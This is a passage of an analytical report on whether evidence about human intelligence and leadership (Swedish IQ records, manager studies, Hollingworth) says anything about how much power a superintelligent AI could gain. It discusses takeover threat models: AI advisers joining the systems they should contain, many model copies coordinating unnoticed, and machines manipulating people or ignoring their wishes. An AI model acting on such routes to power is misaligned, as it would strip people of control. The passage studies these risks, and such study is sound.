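| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.37 | 6.1 |

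Cognitive scores rise with rank, both from councillor to member of parliament and from chief executive of a small company to chief executive of a large one. Family background doesn't explain most of this, since councillors' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. On the usual IQ scale, the averages are about 113 for chief executives of large companies, 110 for members of parliament and 118 for doctors. Of the groups compared, the chief executives had the highest leadership scores and academic economists had some of the lowest.

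These averages might seem to show that intelligence helps people into power only up to a moderate level. They do not, because very intelligent people are rare and have little effect on an average. Suppose that every extra SD of intelligence made a man 2.3 times as likely to head a large company, without limit. Chief executives would still average only about 0.83 SD above the population, almost exactly as they do in Sweden. But a man three SDs above the average would be about 12 times as likely as an average man to become one. (This is original arithmetic, and a relationship that levelled off could fit the same average.)

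The army's scale can't settle the matter because it gives a 9 to everyone more than 1.75 SDs above the average, so a man with an IQ of 127 gets the same score as a man with an IQ of 160. Occupations also reflect what people want to do. A high scorer who becomes a doctor may have had no interest in running a company, and medical schools select for academic ability more directly than voters or company boards do.

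### The 30-point claim

In *Children Above 180 IQ*, published in 1942 after her death, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth wrote that children tend to follow someone brighter than themselves, but that leadership generally fails to form, or breaks down, when the gap exceeds about 30 IQ points. Later retellings turned this observation about leadership among children into the popular claim that two people of any age can't really communicate if their IQs differ by more than 30 points.

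Her evidence cannot support such a limit. The book centres on twelve children with IQs above 180. That is far too few to locate a cut-off, and children that unusual reveal little about gaps of 25 or 35 points. She didn't pair children at different gaps and test how well they understood each other. A child who talks about unfamiliar subjects may also fail to attract followers for reasons other than comprehension, such as different interests or a preference for older company.

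Thirty points also meant something different on the tests of her time, which divided a child's mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. A nine-year-old with an IQ of 130 performed like a child of nearly 12. The gap between that child and an average classmate was partly a gap in development, like the one between pupils three school years apart. For adults, a 30-point gap is a difference in rank among other adults, and Hollingworth's work does not show that it affects conversation in the same way.

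The research on adults also gives no sign that leadership suddenly breaks down at a gap of 30 IQ points. In Simonton's Model 3, a leader 30 points above the group has about two-thirds as much influence as the ideal leader, even though the theory sets the comprehension limit at 16 points. In the ratings study, a manager 30 points above the assumed staff average would have an IQ of 136. The fitted curve predicts the same ratings for that manager as for one with an IQ of 104, but probably only three or four of the 171 managers scored 136 or higher.

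People often talk across gaps of this size. If Swedish doctors average an IQ of 118, a typical doctor who saw a cross-section of the population would score at least 30 points higher than one in five patients. Some of those patients may misunderstand the doctor, but they can still describe their symptoms and follow a course of treatment.

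## The case that the human record carries over to AI

In a 2022 essay, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in detail that superior intelligence would give a machine only limited power. When they posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, they noted that it fitted Barak's views better than Edelman's. Barak is a computer science professor at Harvard who also works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

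Barak and Edelman expect future AI systems to excel at work that people can evaluate quickly, and to have a much smaller advantage over people in work that takes longer to evaluate. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. Barak and Edelman therefore think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

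They also argue that people facing a scheming machine would have AI tools of their own. They ask readers to imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. In their view, the all-AI company would have no insurmountable advantage.

### Why the cleverest people are not in charge

Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests of that skill, about three standard deviations (SD) above the average. In the Swedish records, chief executives of large companies are only 0.85 SD above the average. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are failing to hire cleverer people by mistake, given how much they pay their chief executives.

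A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay replied that a moderate average doesn't show that extra intelligence stops helping, which is consistent with the earlier calculation from the Swedish scores. The commenter added that success also takes charisma, emotional intelligence and luck, which the cleverest people aren't much more likely to have.

A simple model puts numbers on this reply. (The model and its results are original arithmetic, not the commenter's.) Give everyone a leadership score:

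leadership score = w × intelligence + √(1 − w²) × everything else

Both ingredients are measured in SDs and are independent, and w is the weight on intelligence. Suppose the top 1 in 10,000 people by this score become leaders. If scores follow a normal curve, these leaders all score at least 3.72 SDs above the average, and their mean score is 3.96 SDs above it. Their mean intelligence is therefore 3.96w, which matches the Swedish figure of 0.85 when w is about 0.21.

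Under this model, leaders would average three SDs above the mean in intelligence, as Barak and Edelman's test requires, only if the weight were about 0.76. The Swedish average is therefore good evidence that intelligence is not the main factor in leadership. But intelligence could still help at every level, as the table shows for a weight of 0.21.

| Intelligence, in SDs above the average | Number who qualify as leaders, per 10,000 people at that level |
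|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 |

The same weight also gives some support to Barak and Edelman. Someone average in everything else would need intelligence about 17 SDs above average, an IQ of about 360, to reach the threshold. In this model, one extra SD of everything else counts as much as 4.5 SDs of intelligence. The 17 SD figure depends on how selective leadership is. It would be 12 if one in 1,000 people became leaders, and 28 if one in a million did.

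These results assume that intelligence helps at every level, because the formula gives it a fixed weight, and that everyone is a candidate for leadership. If charisma or perseverance tends to accompany intelligence, 0.21 includes their contribution and the direct weight of intelligence is smaller.

Applying the 17 SDs to a machine requires the further assumptions that the weight stays the same far outside the human range and that the machine is average in everything else. A system able to talk to every voter individually might be well above average in some of the other factors, while one legally barred from office would be far below. The model also covers only people whom others choose as leaders, so it can't predict what a system could gain by theft or force.

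Another commenter thought the evidence about chief executives was the weakest point of Barak and Edelman's essay. The commenter argued that experience matters a great deal in the job, that boards don't always pick the best candidate, and that the many kinds of cognitive ability correlate only modestly, so the best strategist may not have the highest IQ. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, likewise replied to Barak and Edelman that IQ stops being a useful measure at high levels because different people excel in different areas.

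Another commenter cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a study of the same Swedish data. It found that each doubling of a company's assets goes with the same increase in its chief executive's cognitive ability, but concluded that the effect was not very large. The commenter also wondered whether Sweden is unusual, because its large-company chief executives score below one estimate for 12.9 million American managers.

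### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that better planners have less of an advantage over longer periods. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over the next few days, but its lead shrinks as the forecast lengthens, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on large numbers of people who are themselves hard to predict. A plan with many branches of moves and countermoves can work in chess, but in a real company it would soon be out of date.

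The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar case in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the particular results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, and that for similar reasons AI developers cannot control what their training produces. Lee accepts this but thinks the same unpredictability also limits machines. Living organisms, wars and elections may be too complex for any intelligence to predict, in which case even a superhuman system would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that such a system would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA".

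Kosoy objected that the comparison with weather fails for things a planner would want to accumulate. Weather forecasts fall back to an average, but economies and technologies have kept growing over long periods. Barak answered that a simple trend captures most of the predictable growth and the rest is noise, so a more complex model would add little.

Another commenter on LessWrong restated the argument as a claim that human strategists already perform close to the best possible level. The evidence about human executives counts against this strong claim. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, the commenter who cited the Swedish study said it is well established that some chief executives consistently achieve better results than others. If all chief executives were near the limit, those differences should be small.

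A planner can also benefit from seeing slightly further than its rivals, even if it can't see years ahead. If better forecasts, each covering only the next week, make one company's capital grow 1% faster than its competitors' every week, the company will be 68% ahead after a year (original arithmetic). Unpredictability makes an elaborate ten-year plot unlikely to succeed, but it does much less to stop a system that revises its plans as events unfold.

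Barak and Edelman can reply that picking investments for the coming week is a short-term task, and that people would have AI tools for it too. Lee illustrates the second point with chess, where a person who runs a copy of the opponent's program and plays its moves has about an even chance of winning. Lee expects rival laboratories to match any new system within months, so the best AI would compete against people advised by the second-best.

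This expectation is reasonable if the advisers are nearly as capable as the system they oppose and actually help. But Barak and Edelman's history of chess gives reason to doubt that the human in such a team would contribute much. Teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but they know of no major tournament for such teams since programs improved sharply, presumably because the human players would now add nothing. In Lee's example, the person wins half the games by doing whatever the program recommends.

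The advisers may also be unreliable. In the discussion of the essay, the commenter who criticised the evidence about chief executives argued that people would come to depend on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and that if alignment remained unsolved, the defenders might join the systems they were supposed to restrain. Another commenter on LessWrong thought that people with AI advisers could still win, because others would trust them more than an AI acting alone. Neither side has evidence from systems far more intelligent than people.

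### Claims about training that have aged

Part of the essay's argument rested on how developers trained AI systems in 2022. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for actions that lead to a good result. Barak and Edelman wrote that success with this method had been very limited outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods.

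They also expected the difficulty to last, because if each action carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk at each step, for example, about 0.6% of attempts would survive 100 steps (original arithmetic). They concluded that powerful systems would learn mainly from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word in a text, and that such training would be unlikely to produce long-term goals.

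Barak and Edelman's description of reinforcement learning is now out of date. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how models improve when they use more computing power on a task. Developers have adopted this approach mainly by using reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of thought before they answer. This training rewards results that a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. The change still fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would improve fastest where someone can evaluate the work.

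In a later post on his blog, Windows on Theory (March 2026), Barak wrote that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially, most visibly on a graph from the evaluation organisation METR. The graph shows the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Those times are hours, whereas Barak and Edelman's argument is about strategies that take years, so the graph does not yet test that argument.

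In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Barak predicted that there would be no clear interval between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and the deployment of powerful AI agents at scale. He concluded that people couldn't wait for an AI scientist to solve AI safety for them. If he is right, there may also be little time when AI only advises before companies let it act on its own.

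### The child and the toy

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would make a machine much better at manipulating people. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone knows how little an intelligence advantage helps.

A parent's explanation often fails with a two-year-old, but parents have other options. They can offer a biscuit, start a different game, or put the toy on a high shelf. Over a longer period, they decide what the child eats, where the family lives and which toys enter the house. The example supports Barak and Edelman if influence means only changing a child's mind by argument, but as an example of power it supports the opposite conclusion.

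One commenter on LessWrong noted that people are better than dogs at getting a dog to give up a bone, because they can distract it or offer something it prefers. The commenter argued that intelligence also helps in persuading adults. Skilled persuaders work out what a disagreement depends on and address that. Many people find this technique hard to learn because it requires keeping several ideas in mind at once. On this view, the returns to intelligence may diminish, but they don't become negligible.

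However, parents' control over children also comes from their size, strength, money and legal authority. A brilliant adult who could communicate with a household only by letter would have a much harder time getting the toy. An AI system without property, legal standing or a body would be closer to the letter writer's position, unless people gave it those advantages or it acquired them itself.

### Authority and resources

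Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, places more weight on such advantages than on planning ability. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals in many areas, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it meant skill with abstract ideas, physicists would be among the most intelligent people, yet they don't run the world.

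Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work together. American presidents, whatever their abilities, have great power because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power, but he thinks that training it to be very good at coding and other economically valuable tasks does not bring it much closer to having power.

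Lee cites Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing, who helped Britain break German codes. None of them gained significant political power. Their ideas were useless without uranium enrichment plants and radio interception stations, which only governments could provide. Allied leaders kept control of the war effort throughout.

The scientists' case is good evidence that an indispensable contribution doesn't automatically bring power. It is weaker evidence about an AI system that sought power, since these scientists had joined the war effort to defeat Germany, not to gain political power. Each scientist also had to rely on many other people to do most of the work. An AI system that could design a plant, manage its construction and operate its machines would depend less on people.

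In the discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that to take over the world, an agent would need to be close to the best in all the relevant areas, including technology research, engineering and running large organisations. Hardly any person is close to the best in all of them, so the participant considered it very unlikely that an AI system would be.

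A person who spends years mastering engineering can't spend those years in politics, but developers can train one AI system in many fields at once. The scarcity of people who excel at everything therefore doesn't show that such AI systems would be equally scarce. Another participant noted that running a multinational company, which people will want AI systems to do, takes many of the same skills as gaining control over people. Companies may therefore build systems with many of those skills for ordinary commercial reasons.

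Experiments on how people respond to instructions from AI systems can help show whether people will grant machines authority. A system can also gain legitimacy indirectly. If a president or chief executive followed an AI adviser's recommendations on every important decision, the adviser would have much of the power of the office even though nobody had appointed it.

### Individuals and groups

Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel argues that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Jones reports that IQ correlates only modestly with income across individuals, while average IQ correlates strongly with prosperity and other national outcomes across countries. Patel attributes this to intelligence having large spillovers, or benefits to other people. He argues that more intelligent societies cooperate and save more, and can coordinate projects as complicated as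 making semiconductors.

An invented example shows how both correlations could hold. Suppose each extra IQ point raises a person's own income by 1%, and each extra point in the national average raises everyone's income by a further 5%. Two neighbours 10 points apart would differ in income by about 10%, but two countries 10 points apart would differ by about 80%.

Patel illustrates the spillovers with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine. Trevithick died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Barak and Edelman make a similar observation about science. They write that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more prior work to build on, not because he was more intelligent.

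The national findings are far more contested than the individual ones. Many studies use averages that the psychologist Richard Lynn and his colleagues compiled. Critics object that some of these averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, that Lynn estimated others from neighbouring countries, and that the tests may not measure the same ability everywhere. Even accurate averages would not show that intelligence makes countries rich, because the better food, health care and schooling in rich countries also raise test scores. Institutions also affect wealth, which helps explain why South Korea is now many times richer than North Korea, although they were one country until 1945.

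Experiments with small groups avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010) reports on 699 people who did a variety of tasks in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. This general ability was not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of its most intelligent member.

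Bates and Gupta (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*, tracing groups' performance to their members' IQs. An online forum's summary of the paper reports that they ran three studies with 312 people and that individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and found strong support for a general group ability. Even if that ability exists, it could depend substantially on how intelligent the members are.

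If groups succeed mainly because their members work well together, AI systems that can exchange information much faster than people can talk may have an advantage. A group of highly intelligent systems should also have an advantage if the members' intelligence matters more. A developer with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of one model, so the gap between individuals and groups makes Patel's argument less reassuring than it may first appear.

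A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people have to combine the strength, social skill and technical knowledge of many individuals, and that the politics of doing so gives power to those who are best at directing others. Thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI could pursue shared goals without that process, the reader argued, and people might find it hard to stop them or even notice.

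Patel does not conclude that AI will remain powerless. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. If he is right, the outcome depends heavily on who directs those companies and whether governments can still regulate them.

A thousand copies of one model may also be a weaker group than their number suggests, because they are likely to share the same blind spots. Members of a human team know different things, so they can catch one another's mistakes. Identical copies also do not automatically work together. If rival companies each used the same model and told it to win customers from the others, the copies would mostly compete, unless they had acquired a common aim that overrode their instructions.

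## The case that the human record does not carry over

The arguments based on Stalin, Turing and Swedish chief executives all compare people with other people. Critics of applying these findings to AI reply that people differ too little from one another for us to learn much about a machine from such comparisons, and that what holds gifted people back may not limit a machine. For evidence about large gaps in intelligence, they compare humans with other species.

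### The 2017 exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

In his essay, Chollet treated intelligence as one part of a larger system that also includes a person's body, surroundings, companions and culture. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He expected an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, to become no more capable than a clever person today. His evidence was that people with extraordinary IQs had not taken over the world or solved its major problems.

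The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered that last claim by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky repeated the names in his reply, which MIRI published, but his main objection was that even these three had ordinary human brains. None had a brain 100 times the usual size, or one that ran 10,000 times faster.

He supports this with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability has ten necessary parts, and half the population has each part. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so each part would almost always be useless to the person who had it, and natural selection would hardly favour it. Complex abilities must therefore depend on genes that nearly everyone shares, apart from the occasional fault. If so, a genius has the same mental machinery as everyone else, with slight variations, and the gap between them is little evidence of how far intelligence could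 go.

The genetic evidence makes it plausible that all people share one design, but their performance could still vary widely, since two runners with the same anatomy can finish a marathon hours apart.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that human limits are not general limits comes from the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and he doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat a low-ranking professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human.

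But Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anyone. Nobody can rerun an election to find out which speech works. Yudkowsky sees no sharp divide between Go and reasoning in general, although he allows that someone might find one. One candidate is Barak and Edelman's distinction between work that people can evaluate quickly and work that takes years.

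Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is far more orderly than the full set of possible problems, and he illustrated the point with a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another head as

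(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about two-thirds. The rule gains nothing on a fair coin, but it adapts to any biased one, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability. A person is more general still and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky knows of no theorem showing that this progression stops at the human level. In the podcast interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet traces part of the disagreement to definitions, saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion uses an implicit definition of intelligence.

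Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole solves the hardest problems, including the design of AI, and that no single machine could replace it. In response, Yudkowsky described a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed the result to how slowly people exchange ideas by talking. However, chess suits a single mind because players can't divide up a move, whereas a thousand people could run a thousand laboratory experiments at once, and one brilliant opponent would find it much harder to keep up with them.

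### The ratings curve at ten standard deviations

The ratings study of managers shows what can go wrong when someone applies a human finding far outside its range. Its slopes imply roughly this curve:

rating = 0.33z − 0.30z²

Here z is a manager's intelligence in standard deviations (SDs) above the sample's average, and the rating is in SDs above or below the rating of a manager with an average intelligence score. Antonakis and colleagues report separate coefficients for each leadership style, and the curve uses the average coefficients for the eight styles with a significant bend.

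| z | Approximate IQ | Predicted rating, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sample average) | 111 | 0 |
| 0.55 (peak of this curve) | 117 | +0.1 |
| 2.84 (highest score in the sample) | 146 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 173 | −5.9 |
| 10 | 235 | −26.7 |

A rating 27 SDs below average is impossible. The questionnaire runs from 0 to 4, and the managers averaged about 2.7 on these styles with an SD of about 0.4, so even a zero from every rater would be only about 6.5 SDs below average. The test score is impossible too. The Wonderlic has 50 questions, and a manager at z = 10 would have to answer about 88 of them correctly. A curve that follows the study's reported peak instead of its slopes is flatter, but it still gives about −18. (The table and these figures are original arithmetic.)

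Other curves could fit the same data on managers but give very different predictions at z = 10. Simonton's formula predicts almost no influence, while a curve that rises and then levels off predicts the same rating that the best managers receive. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether people would reject or follow a vastly more intelligent machine.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Your IQ isn't 160. No one's is* argues that there is little reason to think anyone can measure intelligence at IQs of 150 or 200, so the evidence is thin even near the top of the human range. Placing a machine at z = 10 also assumes that people and machines share a scale, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

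Some AI systems may not be so far outside the range these findings cover. Language models have very little text from people with IQs near 160 to learn from. A forum post, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement), guesses that a model could probably extrapolate from this text to an IQ of 180, maybe 200 and perhaps 220. If that is right, findings about very intelligent people could still be a rough guide to such a model. The guess applies only to learning by imitating text, not to systems that learn from results, as AlphaGo Zero did.

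### What holds gifted people back

A very clever person might gain little power because they feel isolated, have limited time, prefer mathematics to managing people, or handle people badly. An AI system need not share any of these limits. Developers can train it on conversation and negotiation, run many copies at once, and assign it leadership work.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against anthropomorphic reasoning, or assuming that other minds work like human ones. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. As an example of where this fails, he gave old science-fiction magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off an attractive woman. The artists had given a creature with a separate evolutionary history the desires of a human male.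 Yudkowsky also distrusted pictures of superhuman AI that only scale up the differences between clever and average people, such as a machine that publishes better papers or makes more money on the stock market.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation separately from abilities such as hacking and technology research, as one of six that could each give a machine a strategic advantage. His definition of superintelligence, quoted by a commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, includes social skills as well as scientific creativity and general wisdom. A machine that was brilliant at physics but very bad with people would not meet this definition.

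However, developers may not build a machine that meets the definition. If social manipulation is a separate ability, a system could surpass every physicist and still misjudge people. Training on social tasks might correct this, and experiments on persuasion could test whether it does.

It is also doubtful that isolation and mental illness explain why most gifted people lack power. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed 1,500 Californian children with an average IQ of 150, and according to *Does high IQ equal success*, he found most of them socially and physically well adjusted. Teachers had nominated many of the children, which may have favoured sociable ones. Chollet wrote that people with very high IQs are more likely to have certain mental illnesses, but Williams and colleagues (2022), whose paper appears under the *‘high IQ’ tag* on gwern.net, did not find that highly intelligent people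 were more prone to mental disorders. If isolation and illness aren't what keep gifted people from power, a machine gains little by being free of them. Lack of time and interest remain better explanations.

AI systems also have disadvantages that people don't. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people don't understand AI systems well enough to know their values or predict their behavior. An employer therefore has a reason to prefer a person for a sensitive job even when an AI system would do it equally well. Grace also notes that society may deny AI systems the right to own property, vote or receive pay.

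### Humans and other species

No human is ten standard deviations more intelligent than the people around them. Yudkowsky uses the large gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that large differences in cognitive ability bring large differences in control over the environment.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky adds an argument about how the gap arose. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favor larger ones only when the benefits outweigh the extra energy used. Because human ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years, he infers that additional brain size was bringing increasing returns over that period, presumably because the mental "software" was also improving. But these were returns in survival and reproduction, and control over other species did not necessarily increase at the same rate.

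Yudkowsky also compares 2017 with 1517. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. He considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees similar but much larger. Yet people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017. The difference was five centuries of accumulated knowledge, so the example fits the view that culture explains much of human power.

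Grace makes that case by comparing Alice, an imaginary Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an imaginary average American of the twenty-first century who can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the discoveries of millions of people and from banks, communications and trade, which let strangers work together. Grace also observes that elephants, though smarter than gnats, have not conquered them and don't obviously control their environment any better.

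The history of *Homo sapiens* supports the same conclusion. The species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small groups with simple tools, although their brains differed little from those of the people who later built cities. A person alone among chimpanzees, without tools, would not rule them, because an adult chimpanzee is stronger.

Still, learning from culture takes intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by speech and books, did not learn to talk or read. In a forum discussion, *It is a curious fact that child prodigies usually don’t end up contributing much to science or overall culture*, one participant said that people have copied virtually everything that seems uniquely human about them, even counting. The other agreed but replied that some people are much better than others at copying ideas and putting them to new uses.

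The species comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's. A large cognitive advantage made human dominance possible, but dominance also required an enormous population and a very long period of shared learning. Yudkowsky's own 2008 paper lists comparisons between species among the unreliable metaphors for AI.

This narrower claim is not very reassuring, because an AI system, unlike Alice, could on its first day read much of what humanity has written, and developers could copy it thousands of times. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Some knowledge is harder for them to obtain, because people pass it on through habits, apprenticeship and equipment without writing it down.

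### What supports confidence in a large advantage

If the human record does not apply to AI, the belief that a very intelligent machine would become powerful needs other evidence. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Against intelligence*, one participant claimed that power seems "very unrelated to intelligence". Another agreed that superintelligence would not mean omnipotence but thought the first participant's claim went much too far in the opposite direction.

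Grace separates two assumptions behind the expectation that the more intelligent side will win. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even greater share later. The second is that the more intelligent side will gain control even if its opponent starts with more money, allies and legal authority. She considers both questionable. If only the first is true, humanity has the advantage, because it currently controls nearly everything.

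She also argues that an individual twice as clever as anyone else would not get technology twice as good. In a modern economy, most of what a person can do comes from buying what society has already produced, and extra ability earns them a larger share of it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann should not be able to do the same work alone. An AI system may not even get the larger share, because its owners would normally receive whatever its work earns.

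Grace allows for exceptions. If only a handful of people can solve the hardest known mathematics problems, a machine slightly better than they are would surpass all of society at solving them. Some tasks also leave more room for improvement than others. No machine can win at noughts and crosses more reliably than a careful human, and forks are already nearly as good as they can be. She guesses that most of the areas that matter leave plenty of room above human performance, but calls it an open question.

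Some of Grace's evidence comes from people. She estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and remarks that Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. Yudkowsky could dismiss both points by saying that humans are nearly identical, but Grace answers that they are not, at least in chess. About 2,000 points separate the best and worst human players on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By rough guesses from an online forum, 400 to 2,800 points separate an amateur from random play. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games (original arithmetic).

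If human ability covers such a large part of the scale in other fields too, evidence about people is more informative than the range argument implies. Machines can also take decades to cross the human range. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaGo Zero did the equivalent in Go after three days of training, although that figure leaves out decades of earlier research.

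The 2026 dispute centres on Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* uses "superintelligence" to mean that returns to intelligence above the human level are large and that building such systems is practical. A commenter quotes an interview in which Amodei described "diminishing returns to intelligence". Amodei said that chess and Go have a very high ceiling, but that progress in biology requires people to try things in the real world and to obey or change the laws on approving medicines.

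Other commenters thought Amodei was too confident that returns diminish so soon. One argued that people differ greatly in ability even though every brain weighs about three pounds and runs on 20 watts, so returns should start to diminish only far above the human level. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument. If people are too alike for their failure to gain power to count as evidence, their differences in ability can't show that returns stay high. But if small differences between brains do have large effects, Chollet's observation about people with high IQs becomes relevant again.

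The commenter who made the point about brains also doubted that a powerful enough mind would, in principle, need experiments, since the known laws of physics fit on a postcard and the mind could calculate the rest. Others replied that the laws don't reveal particular facts, such as what a dog is. Someone in the exchange thought working out biology from physics would be impractical for a machine, but expected the machine to need far fewer experiments than people do.

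Much of this dispute comes down to how much of the work has to wait for the outside world. Let s be the share that cannot go faster, and suppose that thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/1,000)

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and guesses that their field might advance 50 times faster. That implies that about 2% of the work would not speed up. If the share were 10%, progress would be about ten times faster, and if it were half, only twice as fast. (The formula and the shares are this report's, not Yudkowsky's.) A machine that needed fewer experiments would reduce the share, so the commenters' disagreement about experiments matters a great deal.

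Some of Amodei's limits also depend on what the machine is for. He said in the same interview that an AI that "didn't have to care about us humans" could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. A system that ignored people's wishes would not wait for a regulator to approve a medicine, but it would still have to wait for the cells in its experiments to grow.

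## The case that humans and AI systems share no single scale of intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no definite answer to a question both sides of this dispute ask, which is how far ahead of humans a machine would be. They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that every intelligent being has a place on one scale from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the pace of progress. Even a forecast that machine intelligence will grow exponentially relies on the linear model, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity.

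### Many abilities and no neutral weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Turning this into one number requires listing the possible tasks and deciding how much each one counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to do this. A different list with different weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result.

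MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, provides a small example of the problem. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025). Suppose one model gets 90% of the law questions and 60% of the chemistry questions right, and another does the reverse. Averaging over all the law and chemistry questions gives the first model 86% and the second 64%. Averaging the two subject scores gives both models 75% (original arithmetic).

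Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles a typical human one, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect AI to be "strange", with both superhuman and subhuman abilities and surprising errors even in areas where it is strong. An image classifier that labels most photographs correctly may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On the linear model, this mistake would put the classifier far below any person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat it as a blind spot, comparable to people's susceptibility to optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a system's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

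The lack of neutral weights matters less if a system beats people at every task, because it then scores higher under any weights and only the size of its lead depends on them. Bostrom's superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, comes close to this case, so his idea hardly depends on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds have different architectures. The argument about weights does not establish this separate prediction.

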